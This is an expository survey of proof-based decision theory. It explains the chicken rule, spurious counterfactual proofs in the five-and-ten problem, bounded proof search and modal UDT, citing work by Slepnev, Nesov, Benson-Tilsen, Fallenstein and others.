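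Other proof systems cause trouble only when the agent has a third action. One example is PA with the added axiom "PA proves that PA is inconsistent", which proves □²⊥ but not □⊥. If it proved □⊥, PA would prove "if PA proves that PA is inconsistent, then PA is inconsistent". By Löb's theorem, PA would then prove its own inconsistency, which a sound system can't do. An agent with two actions can use this unsound system safely and takes the ten, but an agent with three takes whichever action it checks last.

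A theorem about the chicken rule has to rule out axioms like these, even though nobody would deliberately give one to an agent. Requiring S to be consistent does not rule them out.

### An agent written as a formula

Nisan's agent of February 2012 has two actions, cooperate and defect, and his theorems use exactly the assumption that two actions call for. The agent is a formula of arithmetic instead of a program with an oracle. A formula can contain □ directly, so no device has to report what PA proves, and no assumption about the device's answers is necessary. The formula defines which action is the agent's choice:

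- If PA proves that the agent cooperates, it defects.
- Otherwise, if PA proves that it defects, it cooperates.
- Otherwise, if PA proves that cooperating pays more than defecting, it cooperates.
- Otherwise, it defects.

This definition refers to the agent it is defining. Nisan removes the circularity with the diagonal lemma, a standard result also used to prove Gödel's incompleteness theorems. For any property that arithmetic can express, the lemma gives a sentence or formula that PA proves equivalent to the claim that its own code number has that property. A program can do the same by quining.

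He first described the function behind this definition as computable, but corrected himself after a reader's question. PA could prove what a computable agent does, but this agent cooperates or defects "unprovably (in PA)".

Nisan states in Lemma 1 when the first two clauses apply. If PA is inconsistent, the agent defects, because the clause for defecting comes first in the formula. If PA is consistent but PA + Con(PA) is not, the agent cooperates. If PA + Con(PA) is consistent, neither clause applies, so the agent compares payoffs.

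He therefore assumes that PA + Con(PA) is consistent. This follows if PA is sound, because Con(PA) is then true, and true axioms can't lead to a contradiction. With this assumption, he shows that in a simple choice where each action has a fixed payoff, the agent cooperates exactly when cooperating has the higher payoff.

### What the agent's own system cannot prove

A consistent S can't prove that the chicken rule never fires. To do that, S would have to prove that "A ≠ a₁" has no proof in S, and Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out such a proof.

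Even though S can't prove that A will get past the chicken step, it can prove that A and another agent B make the same choice, provided they also agree when the rule fires. A commenter on Slepnev's post had argued that S couldn't prove this agreement because it couldn't prove that A would get past the step. Someone replied that the same argument would apply to any agent of this type, yet S can certainly prove that A makes the same choice as A. The commenter then withdrew the argument.

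Nisan uses this in his second proof that two of his agents cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma. Each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 2 and the other gets −1. The two agents use the same formula but have different player numbers, so PA needs an argument to prove that they choose alike. The argument has three cases:

- If PA is inconsistent, both defect.
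- If PA is consistent but PA + Con(PA) is not, both cooperate.
- If PA + Con(PA) is consistent, the rule fires for neither of them. Suppose one player cooperates. PA must then have proved that cooperating pays that player more, and with these payoffs this can only mean 1 for cooperating against 0 for defecting. PA has therefore proved that the two players choose alike. The same proof gives the other player its reason to cooperate.

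The players choose alike in all three cases, so PA proves that they do, even though it can't prove which case holds. PA therefore proves "if I cooperate, I get 1, and if I defect, I get 0" for each player, so both cooperate.

### Proving it from outside

If S is PA, ZFC can prove what A does, but a much weaker system is enough. For the agent that chooses between five and ten, let T be PA plus the axiom "PA + Con(PA) is consistent". By the result for the second action, T proves that PA disproves neither five nor ten. As in Slepnev's second lemma, it follows that A finds only the values 5 and 10, so T proves that A takes ten. For an agent with n actions, the extra axiom has to be "not □ⁿ⊥", where □ means provability in PA.

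The distinction between what S proves and what one can prove about S also matters for agents without the chicken rule. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* describes an agent that takes action 1 if PA proves "A = 1 → U = 10", and otherwise takes action 2. The utility U is 5 for action 2. For action 1, U is 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if PA is inconsistent.

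PA proves that action 1 would pay 0. Suppose, reasoning within PA, that A takes action 1 and doesn't get 0. Then PA is consistent, because otherwise the payment would be 0. A takes action 1 only if PA proves "A = 1 → U = 10", and since PA can verify that proof, it also proves "A = 1". PA therefore proves "U = 10", and hence its own consistency. By Gödel's second theorem, PA is then inconsistent, which contradicts the supposition.

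Reasoning outside PA, we can also show that A takes action 2, because if A took action 1, PA would prove both "U = 10" and "U = 0". The post rules this out by appealing to PA's soundness, but consistency is enough, so PA + Con(PA) can prove that A takes action 2. PA itself can't prove this. If it proved "A = 2", it would also prove "A = 1 → U = 10", because "A = 1" would be provably false, and A would then take action 1.

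A reader of Slepnev's post asked whether some sound system could prove that, for every suitable sound S, A takes only the second box in Newcomb's problem. No sound system can, because the proof would also cover the agent that uses that system as its S. The system would then prove that this agent doesn't take both boxes, and the chicken rule would make the agent take both.

The reader also asked why anyone should trust the system used from outside. One answer was that the usual arguments for the soundness of PA are enough. Another was that the agent already needs an impossible oracle, so also assuming that PA is sound does little harm. Slepnev's agent would work equally well if S were ZFC, but the proof that it works would then have to assume that ZFC is sound, which ZFC cannot prove if it is consistent.

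## An agent that can search only a limited number of proofs

An agent without an oracle has to search for proofs itself. An unlimited search may never end, so the agent needs a limit on the length of the proofs it considers. With that limit, it is an ordinary program that halts, which changes what the chicken rule can do for it.

If A takes ten, S can prove "A = ten" by tracing A's run to the end, and from that it can prove "A ≠ five". This holds however we write A's program, so the rule can't make "A ≠ five" unprovable the way it did with an oracle. As Nesov noted, A only has to avoid finding such a proof before it decides.

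The rule can do this by making the proof long. Suppose A first goes through every proof of up to 1,000 symbols and takes an action at once if one of them shows that A won't take it. If A finds no such proof and later takes ten, then every proof of "A ≠ five" has more than 1,000 symbols, because A would have found a shorter one and taken five. The trace of A's run is one such proof, and it is enormous because it records A's search through all the shorter proofs.

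The limit also has the advantage that S only needs to be consistent, whatever the checking order, whereas Nesov assumes that S is sound. Suppose S has a proof within the limit that A won't take some action. The rule then makes A take an action that S has proved it won't take. Because A's run is a finite calculation, S can also prove that A took that action, so S is inconsistent. This reasoning failed for the oracle agent's second action because S couldn't prove that the first check had found nothing. Here S can prove it, because the check covers only finitely many proofs. The system "PA plus the axiom that PA is inconsistent", which made the oracle agent take five, is therefore harmless to an agent with a limit.

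### Nesov's finite rule

The limit has to be high enough to prevent spurious conditionals as well as direct predictions. In March 2012, Nesov worked out how high it must be. In five-and-ten and in Newcomb's problem, the intended conditionals follow from the code of U alone, so one can write out their proofs and count the symbols. Let L be an upper bound on the lengths of these proofs. A searches for conditionals in order of proof length, so it will have a value for every action by the time it has checked all proofs of length up to L.

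If the rule covers all proofs up to L, A can't predict its own decision before making it, but A could still find a spurious conditional.

Suppose L = 500 and S had a 480-symbol proof of "A = ten → U = 0". A would find it before the 500-symbol proof of "A = ten → U = 10", record 0 for ten and take five. Together, the two proofs would have 980 symbols. Since U can't return both 0 and 10, a few more lines would prove that A doesn't take ten. If those lines needed 40 symbols, S would have a 1,020-symbol proof of "A ≠ ten".

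In general, a spurious proof of at most L symbols gives a disproof of the action at most a little longer than 2L, here 1,040 symbols. Nesov therefore extends the rule to all proofs up to a higher bound M, which covers these disproofs. With M = 1,100, if S had a spurious proof about ten, A would find the disproof of ten and take ten, and S would have proved something false. So if S is sound, it has no spurious proof of 500 symbols or fewer for either action. A then finds no disproof that triggers the rule, finds the values 5 and 10, and takes ten.

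Once A has taken ten, every conditional that starts from "A = five" is provable, including "A = five → U = 1000000". But every proof of that conditional has more than 560 symbols. If one had 560 or fewer, it could be combined with the intended proof for five (at most 500 symbols) and the closing lines (40 symbols) to disprove "A = five" within 1,100 symbols, and the chicken rule would have fired. A searches for conditionals only among proofs of at most 500 symbols, so it never finds this one.

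A rule that covered only 500 symbols would still exclude some spurious proofs. If "A ≠ ten" appears as a line in a proof, the part up to and including that line is a shorter proof of "A ≠ ten". The higher bound is for spurious proofs that reach U = 0 without that line.

Nesov describes the result as the same guarantee that the oracle version gives, except that it requires knowing L. The search also takes a long time, because the number of possible texts grows exponentially with their length, so doubling the length squares their number. The agent no longer needs an impossible device, but no real machine could go through all texts of 1,100 symbols one by one.

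### When a higher bound makes the proofs longer

A reader of Nesov's post asked whether raising the bound might also change L. The bound is part of A's program, so it can affect the length of proofs about A, and for some agents no bound may be high enough. Nesov agreed that this was possible. L doesn't depend on the bound in his example, but in other cases it could, and one then needs an L that is still large enough after M is set above 2L.

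How serious this is depends on what the intended proofs must include about A. If they only have to name A, the effect is small. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) study programs that search for proofs of limited length about one another. They write the limits in binary, where 1,100 takes 11 digits and 1,000,000 takes 20. With limits written this way, raising M from 1,100 to 1,000,000 adds nine symbols each time a proof names A. If the intended proof names A thirty times, L rises from 500 to 770, and M only has to exceed about 1,580.

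The objection is more serious if an intended proof has to show that a search found nothing. For example, U might pay 10 for ten only if another program searches all proofs of up to M symbols and fails to find a certain one. Proving such a failure can take S more than M symbols, as Duclaux and colleagues show with a program called AntiBot. AntiBot searches for a proof, at most k symbols long, that it defects. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise.

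AntiBot consists only of a chicken rule with a limit of k. If S is sound, the search fails and AntiBot defects. Suppose that whenever a search with limit k fails, S can prove in k symbols what the program does as a result. Then S would have a k-symbol proof that AntiBot defects, and AntiBot's search would have found it. So for at least some programs, the proof of failure is longer than the search limit.

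In such a universe, L may be larger than M and may grow each time we raise M. Whether any M is high enough depends on how long proofs of failure have to be. Duclaux and colleagues trace their undecided cases to a question of this sort, namely how many symbols S needs to prove that no proof of up to n symbols ends in a contradiction. The known lower bound is n to some small positive power. To their knowledge, no one has settled whether about n symbols would be enough.

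### A malicious proof searcher

The finite rule protects A against proofs that A finds by its own search. In Slepnev's example of a malicious searcher, published in the same month, another program, Q, gives A a proof that Q has found. Action 1 yields U = 5 and action 2 yields U = 10. Q searches only for a proof of the statement X, "if A takes 1, then U = 5, and if A does not take 1, then U is at most 5".

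Slepnev first tried to write this without Q by giving A a proof about what A does when it receives that same proof. A proof cannot be long enough to contain itself, so *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* instead has X refer to the program that produces the proof.

S proves that a proof of X would make A take 1, which would make X true. By Löb's theorem, S therefore proves X. Nesov remarked in the comments that Q differs from a normal search only in which proofs it accepts. A normal search stops at any proof that settles the question, while Q skips the natural proofs and stops only at a proof of X. He called this "motivated skepticism".

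Slepnev's agent had no chicken rule, but the finite rule would not have changed the outcome. Suppose that A, before it looks at Q's proof, goes through all proofs of up to M symbols and takes any action that one of them rules out. The Löbian step now also needs the fact that the rule doesn't fire. If S is sound, the rule doesn't fire, and S can prove this by going through the finitely many proofs. That makes the proof of X very long, but Löb's theorem applies to proofs of any length and Q searches without a limit. Q therefore still finds a proof of X, and A still takes 1 and gets 5.

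The finite rule therefore fails against Slepnev's searcher as he wrote it, although it does force Q's proof to be long. A proof of X, together with the intended proof that action 2 yields 10, shows that A doesn't take 2. With L = 500 and M = 1,100, the rule would have fired if Q's proof had 560 symbols or fewer. A can use this by refusing any supplied proof of more than 500 symbols.

If A refused long proofs, it would take 2 and X would be false. A sound S would then have no proof of X, so Q would search forever, and U, which has to run Q, would never return anything. Q therefore needs a limit too, after which it hands over nothing. If that limit is 500, Q finds no proof of X, and A chooses for itself and gets 10. If A accepts proofs of any length and Q's limit is far enough above M, the trick works again. How far above M the limit must be depends on the length of S's shortest proof that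 A's rule doesn't fire, which is again a question about proofs that a search fails.

The oracle version doesn't have this gap. If S proved X, it would also prove that A doesn't take 2, and the rule would apply no matter how long the proof was.

A reader asked whether a universe could similarly mislead an agent that does its own search, shortest proofs first. Slepnev didn't know. Another reader proposed a universe that searches for a proof of X and, if it finds one, sets the payoffs so that X is true. Slepnev objected that the agent might find some other proof first and act on that, so the Löbian step would fail. The second reader then changed the universe so that X was provable, but noticed that it would now withhold the 10 from every agent, so an agent there loses nothing by its way of reasoning. For an agent with the finite rule, the calculation with L and M shows that no universe can place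 a spurious conditional before the intended proofs if those proofs have at most L symbols and S is consistent.

### Proofs about what goes along with the action

One critic of the rule describes an agent that pictures a number only just before choosing it. Suppose the agent chooses five. With enough knowledge of the agent, one might prove that it will picture only five without first proving what it will choose. One can also prove that if it chooses ten, it will picture ten. Choosing ten would therefore contradict the first proof, and from that contradiction one can prove that choosing ten yields any utility whatsoever. The critic argues that the chicken rule doesn't help, because the agent has proved only what it will picture, not what it will choose.

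The same critic raises a second case, in which a perfect predictor replaces the picture. One proves from how the predictor works that it will predict five. If the agent chose ten, the predictor would have predicted ten, which again contradicts what was proved.

For an agent with an oracle, neither case is a problem. If S proves "A pictures five" and "if A takes ten, A does not picture five", then S also proves "A ≠ ten". The oracle reports everything S proves, even if nobody has written out that last step. The rule would then fire, so a sound S that proves the link between picture and action can't prove which picture A will have. The same holds for the predictor's output and for anything else that S can link to the action.

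An agent with a limited proof search has to count symbols. Suppose the proof about the picture has 900 symbols, the proof of the link 300, and the closing lines 40. The disproof of ten then has 1,240 symbols, and a rule with M = 1,100 misses it. This does no harm in the example with L = 500, because A stops searching at 500 symbols and the proof of a spurious conditional built on this disproof is longer than 1,240.

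The spurious proof can do harm if the designer sets L too low. Slepnev pointed out that a long computation in U lengthens the natural proof but not the spurious one. Suppose the intended proof for ten has 5,000 symbols, but the designer thought 500 would be enough and set M at 1,100. If A keeps searching until it has a value for each action, it may find the spurious conditional at a proof length of about 1,250 symbols, record 0 for ten and take five. With L = 5,000 and M a little above 10,000, the rule would have covered the disproof. The picture gives S another way to prove "A ≠ ten", but the bound covers every proof of that length, so the risk is in misjudging L.

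### A rule that doesn't need to know L

A proposal from 2023 tries to do without L. Its author wanted to avoid oracles and arrived at the chicken rule independently, as readers soon pointed out. The agent takes its actions one at a time. For ten, say, it goes through all proofs of length 0, then 1, then 2 and so on, and looks for two things at once:

- If a proof shows "A = ten → U = u" for some number u, it notes u, finishes the proofs of that length, and goes on to the next action.
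- If a proof shows "A ≠ ten", it takes ten immediately.

When the agent has a value for every action, it takes the action with the highest value. The search is sure to end only if S proves some utility for each action, which the proposal assumes.

The rule now covers exactly as many proofs as the agent needs. If the shortest conditional about ten has n symbols, then no proof of "A ≠ ten" has n symbols or fewer, provided S is consistent. The agent therefore can't have reached its value for ten by first proving that it won't take ten and then deriving an arbitrary value from that. The author compares the added line to the trick the logician J. Barkley Rosser used to strengthen Gödel's proof that some sentences are undecidable, so that it needed only consistency.

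This is weaker than Nesov's guarantee. If the spurious proof again has 480 symbols and the intended proof has 500, the agent finds the spurious one first, records 0 for ten and moves on. The disproof that would have triggered the rule has 1,020 symbols, so the agent never reaches it. The author suggests searching a little further, for example to n + 100, but that is only 580 here. Even 2n + 40 would be only 1,000. The length of the disproof depends on the intended proof, which the agent hasn't found yet, so the agent can't work out how far to search from the spurious proof alone. Nesov's agent can work out how far to search because it is given L.

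### Löb's theorem with a limit on length

According to a reply to the 2023 proposal, results of this kind also hold without an oracle, by a variant of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. Critch (2016) introduced such a variant in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* because real systems that reason about themselves have limited memory and speed.

The theorem concerns a sentence φ that mentions a limit k, for example "the agent with limit k takes five". Suppose S proves, for all k above some number, that if φ has a proof of at most k symbols, then φ is true. Then, once k is large enough, S proves φ in at most k symbols. An agent therefore can't rely on a limit alone to avoid spurious proofs. If its limit is large and it has no chicken rule, the same kind of argument can apply to it as to an agent that searches forever.

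Duclaux and colleagues found that this happens in DIMCID, a program from the literature whose name stands for "defect if my cooperation implies your defection". It plays the prisoner's dilemma by looking for a proof of at most k symbols that if it cooperates, its opponent defects. If it finds one, it defects, and otherwise it cooperates. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) had expected it to cooperate with an opponent that always cooperates.

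Duclaux and colleagues prove that for large k, DIMCID defects against every opponent. Suppose S has a short proof that DIMCID defects. Then "if DIMCID cooperates, the opponent defects" is also provable, because its "if" part is provably false. DIMCID finds that proof and defects. So DIMCID defects if S has a short proof that it does, and by the bounded theorem S has such a proof. The argument doesn't depend on the opponent's program. This is the same fault as in the five-and-ten problem, but in an agent without an oracle. The derivation has passed a mechanical check.

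The finite rule would repair DIMCID in the case that Critch, Dennis and Russell considered. Let L be the length of a proof that the opponent cooperates, and let the rule cover all proofs up to a little more than k + L symbols. If S had a k-symbol proof that DIMCID's cooperation implies the opponent's defection, the two proofs together would show that DIMCID doesn't cooperate. The rule would then make DIMCID cooperate, so S would be inconsistent. If S is consistent, it therefore has no such proof, and DIMCID cooperates because its search finds nothing.

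"Large enough" is still vague. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, lists the required length of a Löbian proof as an open problem: if S proves "if S proves P, then P" in k symbols, how many symbols may the shortest proof of P need? He writes that an explicit polynomial bound would turn the argument "from a possibility theorem into a budget". He suggests starting with a weak proof system and two specific programs, each of which cooperates if it can prove that the other does, and recording the smallest search limit at which they cooperate.

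Part of the answer depends on how efficiently S can check its own proofs. Critch had assumed that if a sentence has a proof of a given length, S can confirm this with a proof of proportional length. Duclaux and colleagues prove a weaker bound for their own system, a polynomial of degree 16, and show that it is sufficient for the bounded theorem. Their results about DIMCID and similar programs hold above some limit that they show exists but do not calculate. An agent without the chicken rule may therefore be safe if its searches are short enough, but there is no figure yet for how short.

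## Agents that look for the best outcome first

An agent with an oracle doesn't need a separate chicken step if it asks its questions in the right order. In August 2014, Benson-Tilsen worked out how the agent's choice depends on that order. He found that one order serves the same purpose as the chicken rule, and he argued that no other order is safe in every universe.

### Two possible records for each action

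Benson-Tilsen's agent A has a finite number of numbered actions and no chicken rule. For each action a, it has a list of the possible utilities in a fixed order. It goes down the list and, for each utility u, asks the oracle whether S proves A = a → U = u. It records the first u for which the answer is yes, then does the same for the next action. After checking every action, it takes the one with the highest recorded utility, or the highest-numbered of these if there is a tie.

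He makes two assumptions about the universe. The first is that the payoff depends only on the action, so any two agents that take the same action get the same utility, which we can call the action's true utility. The second is that the universe is transparent, meaning that for every action a with true utility u, S proves "if the agent takes a, the utility is u". The five-and-ten problem meets both conditions.

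A then records either an action's true utility or the first value on its list. Since S proves the conditional with the true utility, A's search stops there at the latest. Suppose it stops earlier. S has then proved two conditionals that give the action different utilities, so S also proves that A doesn't take the action. From this S can derive every conditional about the action, including the one with the first value on the list. The oracle therefore answers yes to A's first question about the action, and A records that first value.

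So A records the first value on the list if S proves that A doesn't take the action, and the true utility otherwise. The rest of the list makes no difference. S can also prove all this about A, which allows Löb's theorem to apply.

### Predicting the choice

The agent that went wrong in the nine-line proof about five-and-ten had a list for five that began with 5 and a list for ten that began with 0. The result about the two possible records replaces the two starred steps of that proof. S can prove that if S disproves ten, A records 5 for five and 0 for ten, and so takes five. By Löb's theorem, S disproves ten, so A takes five and gets 5.

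With two actions, A takes the worse one exactly when the better one's first value is lower than both the worse one's true utility and its first value. Benson-Tilsen says that the worse action then "dominates" the better one. Here the better action's first value is 0, and the worse action's true utility and first value are both 5.

The worse action's first value matters as well. Suppose the list for ten begins with 3 and the list for five begins with 0. If A took five, it would record the true value, 5, for five, because a sound S doesn't disprove the action A takes. It would have to record 3 for ten, since it would have taken ten if it had recorded 10, so S would have disproved ten. But S could then prove that A records 3 for ten, and that if S disproved five as well, A would record 0 for five and take ten. By Löb's theorem, S would then disprove five, the action A takes, and would be unsound.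 So A takes ten, even though the first value on the list for ten is below 5.

Any number of actions can be compared in pairs. The better action wins its pair unless the worse one dominates it. Equal numbers count in favour of the action that wins ties. Benson-Tilsen proves that exactly one action, which he calls "safe", wins all its comparisons, and that A takes it. Winning is transitive, so we can find the safe action in a single pass by comparing each action with the winner so far.

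For example, a third action, twenty, could pay 20 and have a list that begins with 7. The lists for five and ten begin with 5 and 0, as in the first case, so five still beats ten. Twenty beats both because 7 is higher than five's true utility and ten's first value. A takes twenty, the best action available, even though it has recorded a spurious 0 for ten.

### Starting with the highest value

Suppose A instead goes through the possible utilities from highest to lowest. Let these be 100, 10, 5 and 0, so that both lists in five-and-ten begin with 100. If S disproved either action, A would record 100 for it. Neither action really has utility 100, so A would record 100 only for a disproved action, and would then take an action that S had disproved. A sound S therefore disproves neither action. A records 5 for five and 10 for ten, and takes ten.

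A's first question about each action is now equivalent to the chicken question of whether S proves that A does not take that action. For example, S can prove "A = ten → U = 10", so it proves "A = ten → U = 100" exactly when it proves "A ≠ ten". Benson-Tilsen also lets the lists begin with ∞, a symbol that ranks above every number and that U never returns. In any transparent universe, S then proves "A = a → U = ∞" exactly when it proves "A ≠ a". The remaining difference from Slepnev's agent is that A finishes all its questions before it acts on a disproof.

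Like Slepnev's agent, this one needs S to be sound. If S is PA with the axiom "PA is inconsistent" and ties go to ten, S again disproves five but not ten. A therefore records 100 for five and 10 for ten, and takes the five.

### Why other orders can fail

Benson-Tilsen's corollary is labelled "Playing chicken with the universe is the only way to win". According to the corollary, someone who must choose A's lists knowing only which actions and utilities are possible can guarantee the best result only by starting every list with the highest possible utility or with ∞.

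Such lists are enough. If S disproves some action, A records the top value for it and then takes an action with that value recorded. Since S is sound, the record for the action A takes is true. If the top value is ∞, S therefore can't disprove any action, because U never returns ∞. If the top value is the highest possible utility, A gets that utility. If S disproves nothing, all the records are true and A takes the best action.

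To see why other lists fail, let a be the action whose list begins with the lowest value (if actions tie, the lowest-numbered one). Suppose this value is 10, and that 50 and 100 are also possible. Let b be any other action. In one of the universes A might be in, action a yields utility 100 and b yields 50. There b dominates a, because b's true utility is above 10 and b's first value ranks above a's. A therefore doesn't take a, and doesn't get the utility of 100.

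This proof needs two possible utilities above the lowest first value. If there is only one, the corollary has a small exception. Suppose A has two actions and the only possible utilities are 0, 5 and 10. The list for the action that wins ties can begin with 5, provided that the other list begins with 10. A would choose wrongly by taking the other action only if that action gave 5 or less and the tie-winner gave more. But the tie-winner's record would then be at least 5, so A would take the tie-winner. A can't choose wrongly by taking the tie-winner either, because its record would be true and the better action's record would be higher. If there is no highest possible utility, there are always two above any first value, so the exception disappears.

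"The only way to win" is a strong phrase for what the corollary establishes. Another order can do well in a particular universe, as the order with twenty did. Someone who knew the payoffs could begin each list with the true utility, and A would never record anything else. The corollary also assumes that S can prove what each action leads to. If U contains another agent with an oracle, S may be unable to prove this, because it can't even prove that the other agent's oracle ever answers no. The corollary compares search orders for only one kind of agent, and leaves open whether an agent that used the oracle's answers differently could win without the rule.

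A later theorem closes much of this last gap. It covers every agent that learns about U only by asking whether S proves conditionals of the form "A = a → U = u" and that reaches a decision whatever combination of answers it might receive. The universe is still transparent, and utilities have no upper limit.

Suppose such an agent has two actions, b and c, and takes b when all the answers are yes. Suppose also that, for some payoff of b, the agent takes b when S disproves c but not b. In a universe with that payoff, S can prove that if it disproves c, the agent doesn't take c. By Löb's theorem, S disproves c. This argument doesn't depend on c's payoff, so the agent gives up c even if c's payoff is a million times b's. An agent that does best in every such universe must therefore take c when S disproves c but not b.

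If S disproved b, it would also prove that not all the answers are yes, since the agent takes b when they are. S would then have proved its own consistency, so by Gödel's theorem it would be inconsistent. All the answers would therefore be yes, and the agent would take b. The agent thus behaves like one with the chicken rule that checks b first and c second. With more actions, the same argument applies to each in turn, although the utilities of the earlier actions may determine which one comes next.

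### A choice of chocolate

Slepnev arrived at an agent of this kind in a different way, using provability logic. Its formulas are built from letters that stand for sentences, the usual "and", "or", "not" and "if", and the box □, read as "PA proves". The standard system of provability logic, GL (for Gödel and Löb), is much simpler than arithmetic. A computer can decide whether GL proves a given formula, and Robert Solovay showed that GL captures exactly the general laws of provability in PA.

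Slepnev, in *Models of decision-making based on logical counterfactuals*, starts with an offer of chocolate. Let the sentence A be true if the agent says yes, and let U be true if it gets the chocolate. The agent follows the rule "if PA proves that saying yes leads to chocolate, say yes, otherwise say no":

A ↔ □(A → U)

If the offer is "say yes and you get chocolate, say no and you don't", then U ↔ A. The agent's rule becomes A ↔ □(A → A). PA proves "A → A", so A is true and the agent gets the chocolate.

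Now reverse the offer, so that only "no" brings chocolate and U ↔ ¬A. The rule becomes A ↔ □(A → ¬A). But "A → ¬A" is just a roundabout way of writing "¬A", so we have

A ↔ □¬A

The agent says yes if PA proves that it says no. This is the chicken rule for saying yes, though nobody wrote it into the agent. If PA is consistent, it has no such proof, just as with the first action that Slepnev's 2011 agent checks. The agent says no and gets the chocolate.

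Each of these rules defines A in terms of itself. A theorem about GL justifies such definitions. If the letter being defined occurs only inside boxes on the right-hand side, the equation has a solution that doesn't contain the letter, and GL proves any two solutions equivalent. Logicians call the solution a fixed point. For the first offer, the fixed point is a sentence that is always true, and for the second it is □⊥, which is false if PA is consistent.

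In *From halting oracles to modal logic*, Fallenstein (2015) explains what the boxes mean for programs. The universe can run the agent, so A may occur outside boxes in the definition of U. The agent can't run the universe that contains it and has to reason about it through proofs, so U occurs only inside boxes in the definition of A. Fallenstein also shows how to turn an agent with an oracle into modal formulas. The method is to list every set of answers the oracle could give, run the agent's code on each set, and write down which sets lead to which action. Since the formulas have computable fixed points, an ordinary program can work out what the oracle agent would do.

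### Modal UDT

The general version of the chocolate agent, which decision theorists call modal UDT, comes from cousin_it (2017), in *Using modal fixed points to formalize logical causality*, a post that Slepnev wrote in 2014 and that now carries a later date. It handles any finite number of actions and outcomes. The agent finds all provable conditionals from an action to an outcome and takes the action with the best outcome. One can get the same choice by searching in order:

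1. For the best outcome, go through the actions one by one. If S proves that an action leads to this outcome, take that action.
2. If there is no such action, do the same for the next-best outcome, and so on down.
3. If no conditional is provable at all, take a fixed default action.

Benson-Tilsen's agent with descending lists goes through the utilities separately for each action, while modal UDT goes through the actions separately for each outcome. Both choose an action with the highest provable outcome.

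Slepnev's slides list the questions the agent asks in Newcomb's problem. The agent starts with 1,001,000 dollars, the contents of both boxes, which no choice can bring. It first asks whether S proves that taking only the second box yields this amount. S also proves that this action yields 1,000,000, so if the answer were yes, S would have disproved the action. The agent would then take only the second box, so S would be unsound. The same holds for the second question, whether S proves that taking both boxes yields 1,001,000. The third question is whether S proves that taking only the second box yields 1,000,000. It does, so the agent takes only the second box. The first two questions, about the impossible prize, serve as the chicken step.

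The slides also apply the method to an absent-minded driver, who must go straight on at one intersection and turn off at the next to get home. The driver can't tell the intersections apart, but can base the decision at each one on a fresh coin toss. An action is now a plan, such as "go straight on heads, turn off on tails". There are four such plans and four equally likely sequences of tosses. The agent asks whether some plan provably brings the driver home for all four sequences, then for exactly three, then two, then one. No plan works for more than one sequence. The answer to an earlier question can be yes only if S disproves a plan, and the agent would then carry out a plan that S had disproved. A sound S rules this out, so the agent ends up with a plan that works for one sequence in four.

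In the comments on his post, Slepnev said that the chicken rule was "gone now" and that he couldn't remember why it had been necessary. Abram Demski pointed out that the agent still has an implicit chicken rule. If S proves that the agent won't take some action, it also proves that this action leads to the best outcome, so the agent will choose it. Fallenstein explained that Slepnev's first oracle agent needed the explicit rule because it looked for only one utility per action, so a spurious proof could give a low value as easily as a high one. Fallenstein had learned of the implicit version from Will Sawin and guessed that it hadn't been obvious in 2011.

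### Spurious proofs that do no harm

The implicit rule protects the agent's payoff but allows some spurious proofs. Slepnev's post originally claimed that it allowed none. Fallenstein corrected this with a version of five-and-ten in which 10 is the best possible outcome and the agent considers taking ten before taking five.

The agent first checks whether S proves "A = ten → U = 10". S does, so the agent takes ten without checking anything else. S can verify this short calculation, so it proves that the agent takes ten and doesn't take five. S therefore also proves the spurious "A = five → U = 10", but this does no harm because the agent already gets 10.

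If the agent considers five before ten, it still takes ten, but S can no longer prove that it will. The agent first checks whether S proves "A = five → U = 10", which is equivalent to S proving that the agent doesn't take five. If S proved this, the agent would take five, so a sound S doesn't prove it. But S can't prove that it doesn't, so it can't rule out the agent taking five. The agent finds no proof, moves on to the next question and takes ten.

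The agent is therefore guaranteed to get the best possible outcome unless S disproves no action. If S disproves an action, it also proves that this action leads to the best outcome, so the agent's search ends in the first round. The agent then takes either the disproved action or an earlier one that also provably leads to the best outcome. Since S is sound, the agent gets that outcome. Slepnev's 2011 agent, by contrast, never allows S to disprove any action, even when a disproof would be harmless.

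### Problems designed to defeat one agent

Modal UDT is still not the best agent for every problem. For any agent, one can design a problem on which it does worse than a very simple rival, even if the payoff depends only on the action.

The idea comes from *Problematic Problems for TDT*, a LessWrong post by drnickbone. TDT, or timeless decision theory, is an older relative of UDT, and agents that run it take only the second box in Newcomb's problem. The post sets aside, as plainly unfair, a version in which the predictor leaves that box empty whenever it detects a player who runs TDT. In the fairer version, the predictor has simulated a TDT agent facing the same offer and filled the second box only if the simulated agent took that box alone, so every player finds the same boxes. A player who runs TDT reasons as in the ordinary problem, takes only the second box, and leaves with $1,000,000,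 while another player can take both and leave with $1,001,000.

In provability logic, the corresponding problems are known as "evil" decision problems. An evil problem for a given agent is a universe that computes what that agent does in that same universe. Any agent facing the problem gets the second-best outcome if it takes the computed action and the best outcome if it takes a different one. The definition is circular, but the fixed-point theorem guarantees that it has a solution. The given agent always gets the second-best outcome, because its action is the one the universe computes.

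In the evil problem for modal UDT, with PA as the proof system and two actions, 1 and 2, PA can prove that the agent matches the prediction and gets the second-best outcome. So PA proves "action 1 leads to the best outcome" only if it proves that the agent doesn't take action 1, and the same holds for action 2. The agent's first two questions are again chicken questions, and the answer to both is no. Its third question is whether action 1 leads to the second-best outcome. PA proves that it does, so the agent takes action 1, although an agent that always takes action 2 does better.

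### More axioms for harder problems

The same method succeeds on this problem with a stronger proof system. If an agent checks action 1 before action 2, PA proves that the agent doesn't take action 2 only if PA proves its own inconsistency. The stronger system is PA plus the true axiom that PA doesn't prove its own inconsistency. This system proves that the original agent takes action 1, and hence that action 2 leads to the best outcome for any other agent. Modal UDT with the stronger system therefore takes action 2 and gets the best outcome.

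This example generalizes. A decision problem is provably extensional if GL proves that two agents who take the same action get the same outcome. For every such problem expressible in provability logic, there is a true axiom such that modal UDT, searching for proofs in PA plus that axiom, gets the best outcome any agent can get.

To prove this, let the axiom state the true outcome of each action. Suppose the best of these outcomes is o, and action a leads to it. The extended system proves that if the agent takes a, it gets o, so the search ends by the time it reaches o and a. If it ends earlier, the agent takes some other action that provably leads to an outcome at least as good as o. The system is sound, so the agent gets that outcome. Nothing better than o is available, so the outcome is exactly as good as o.

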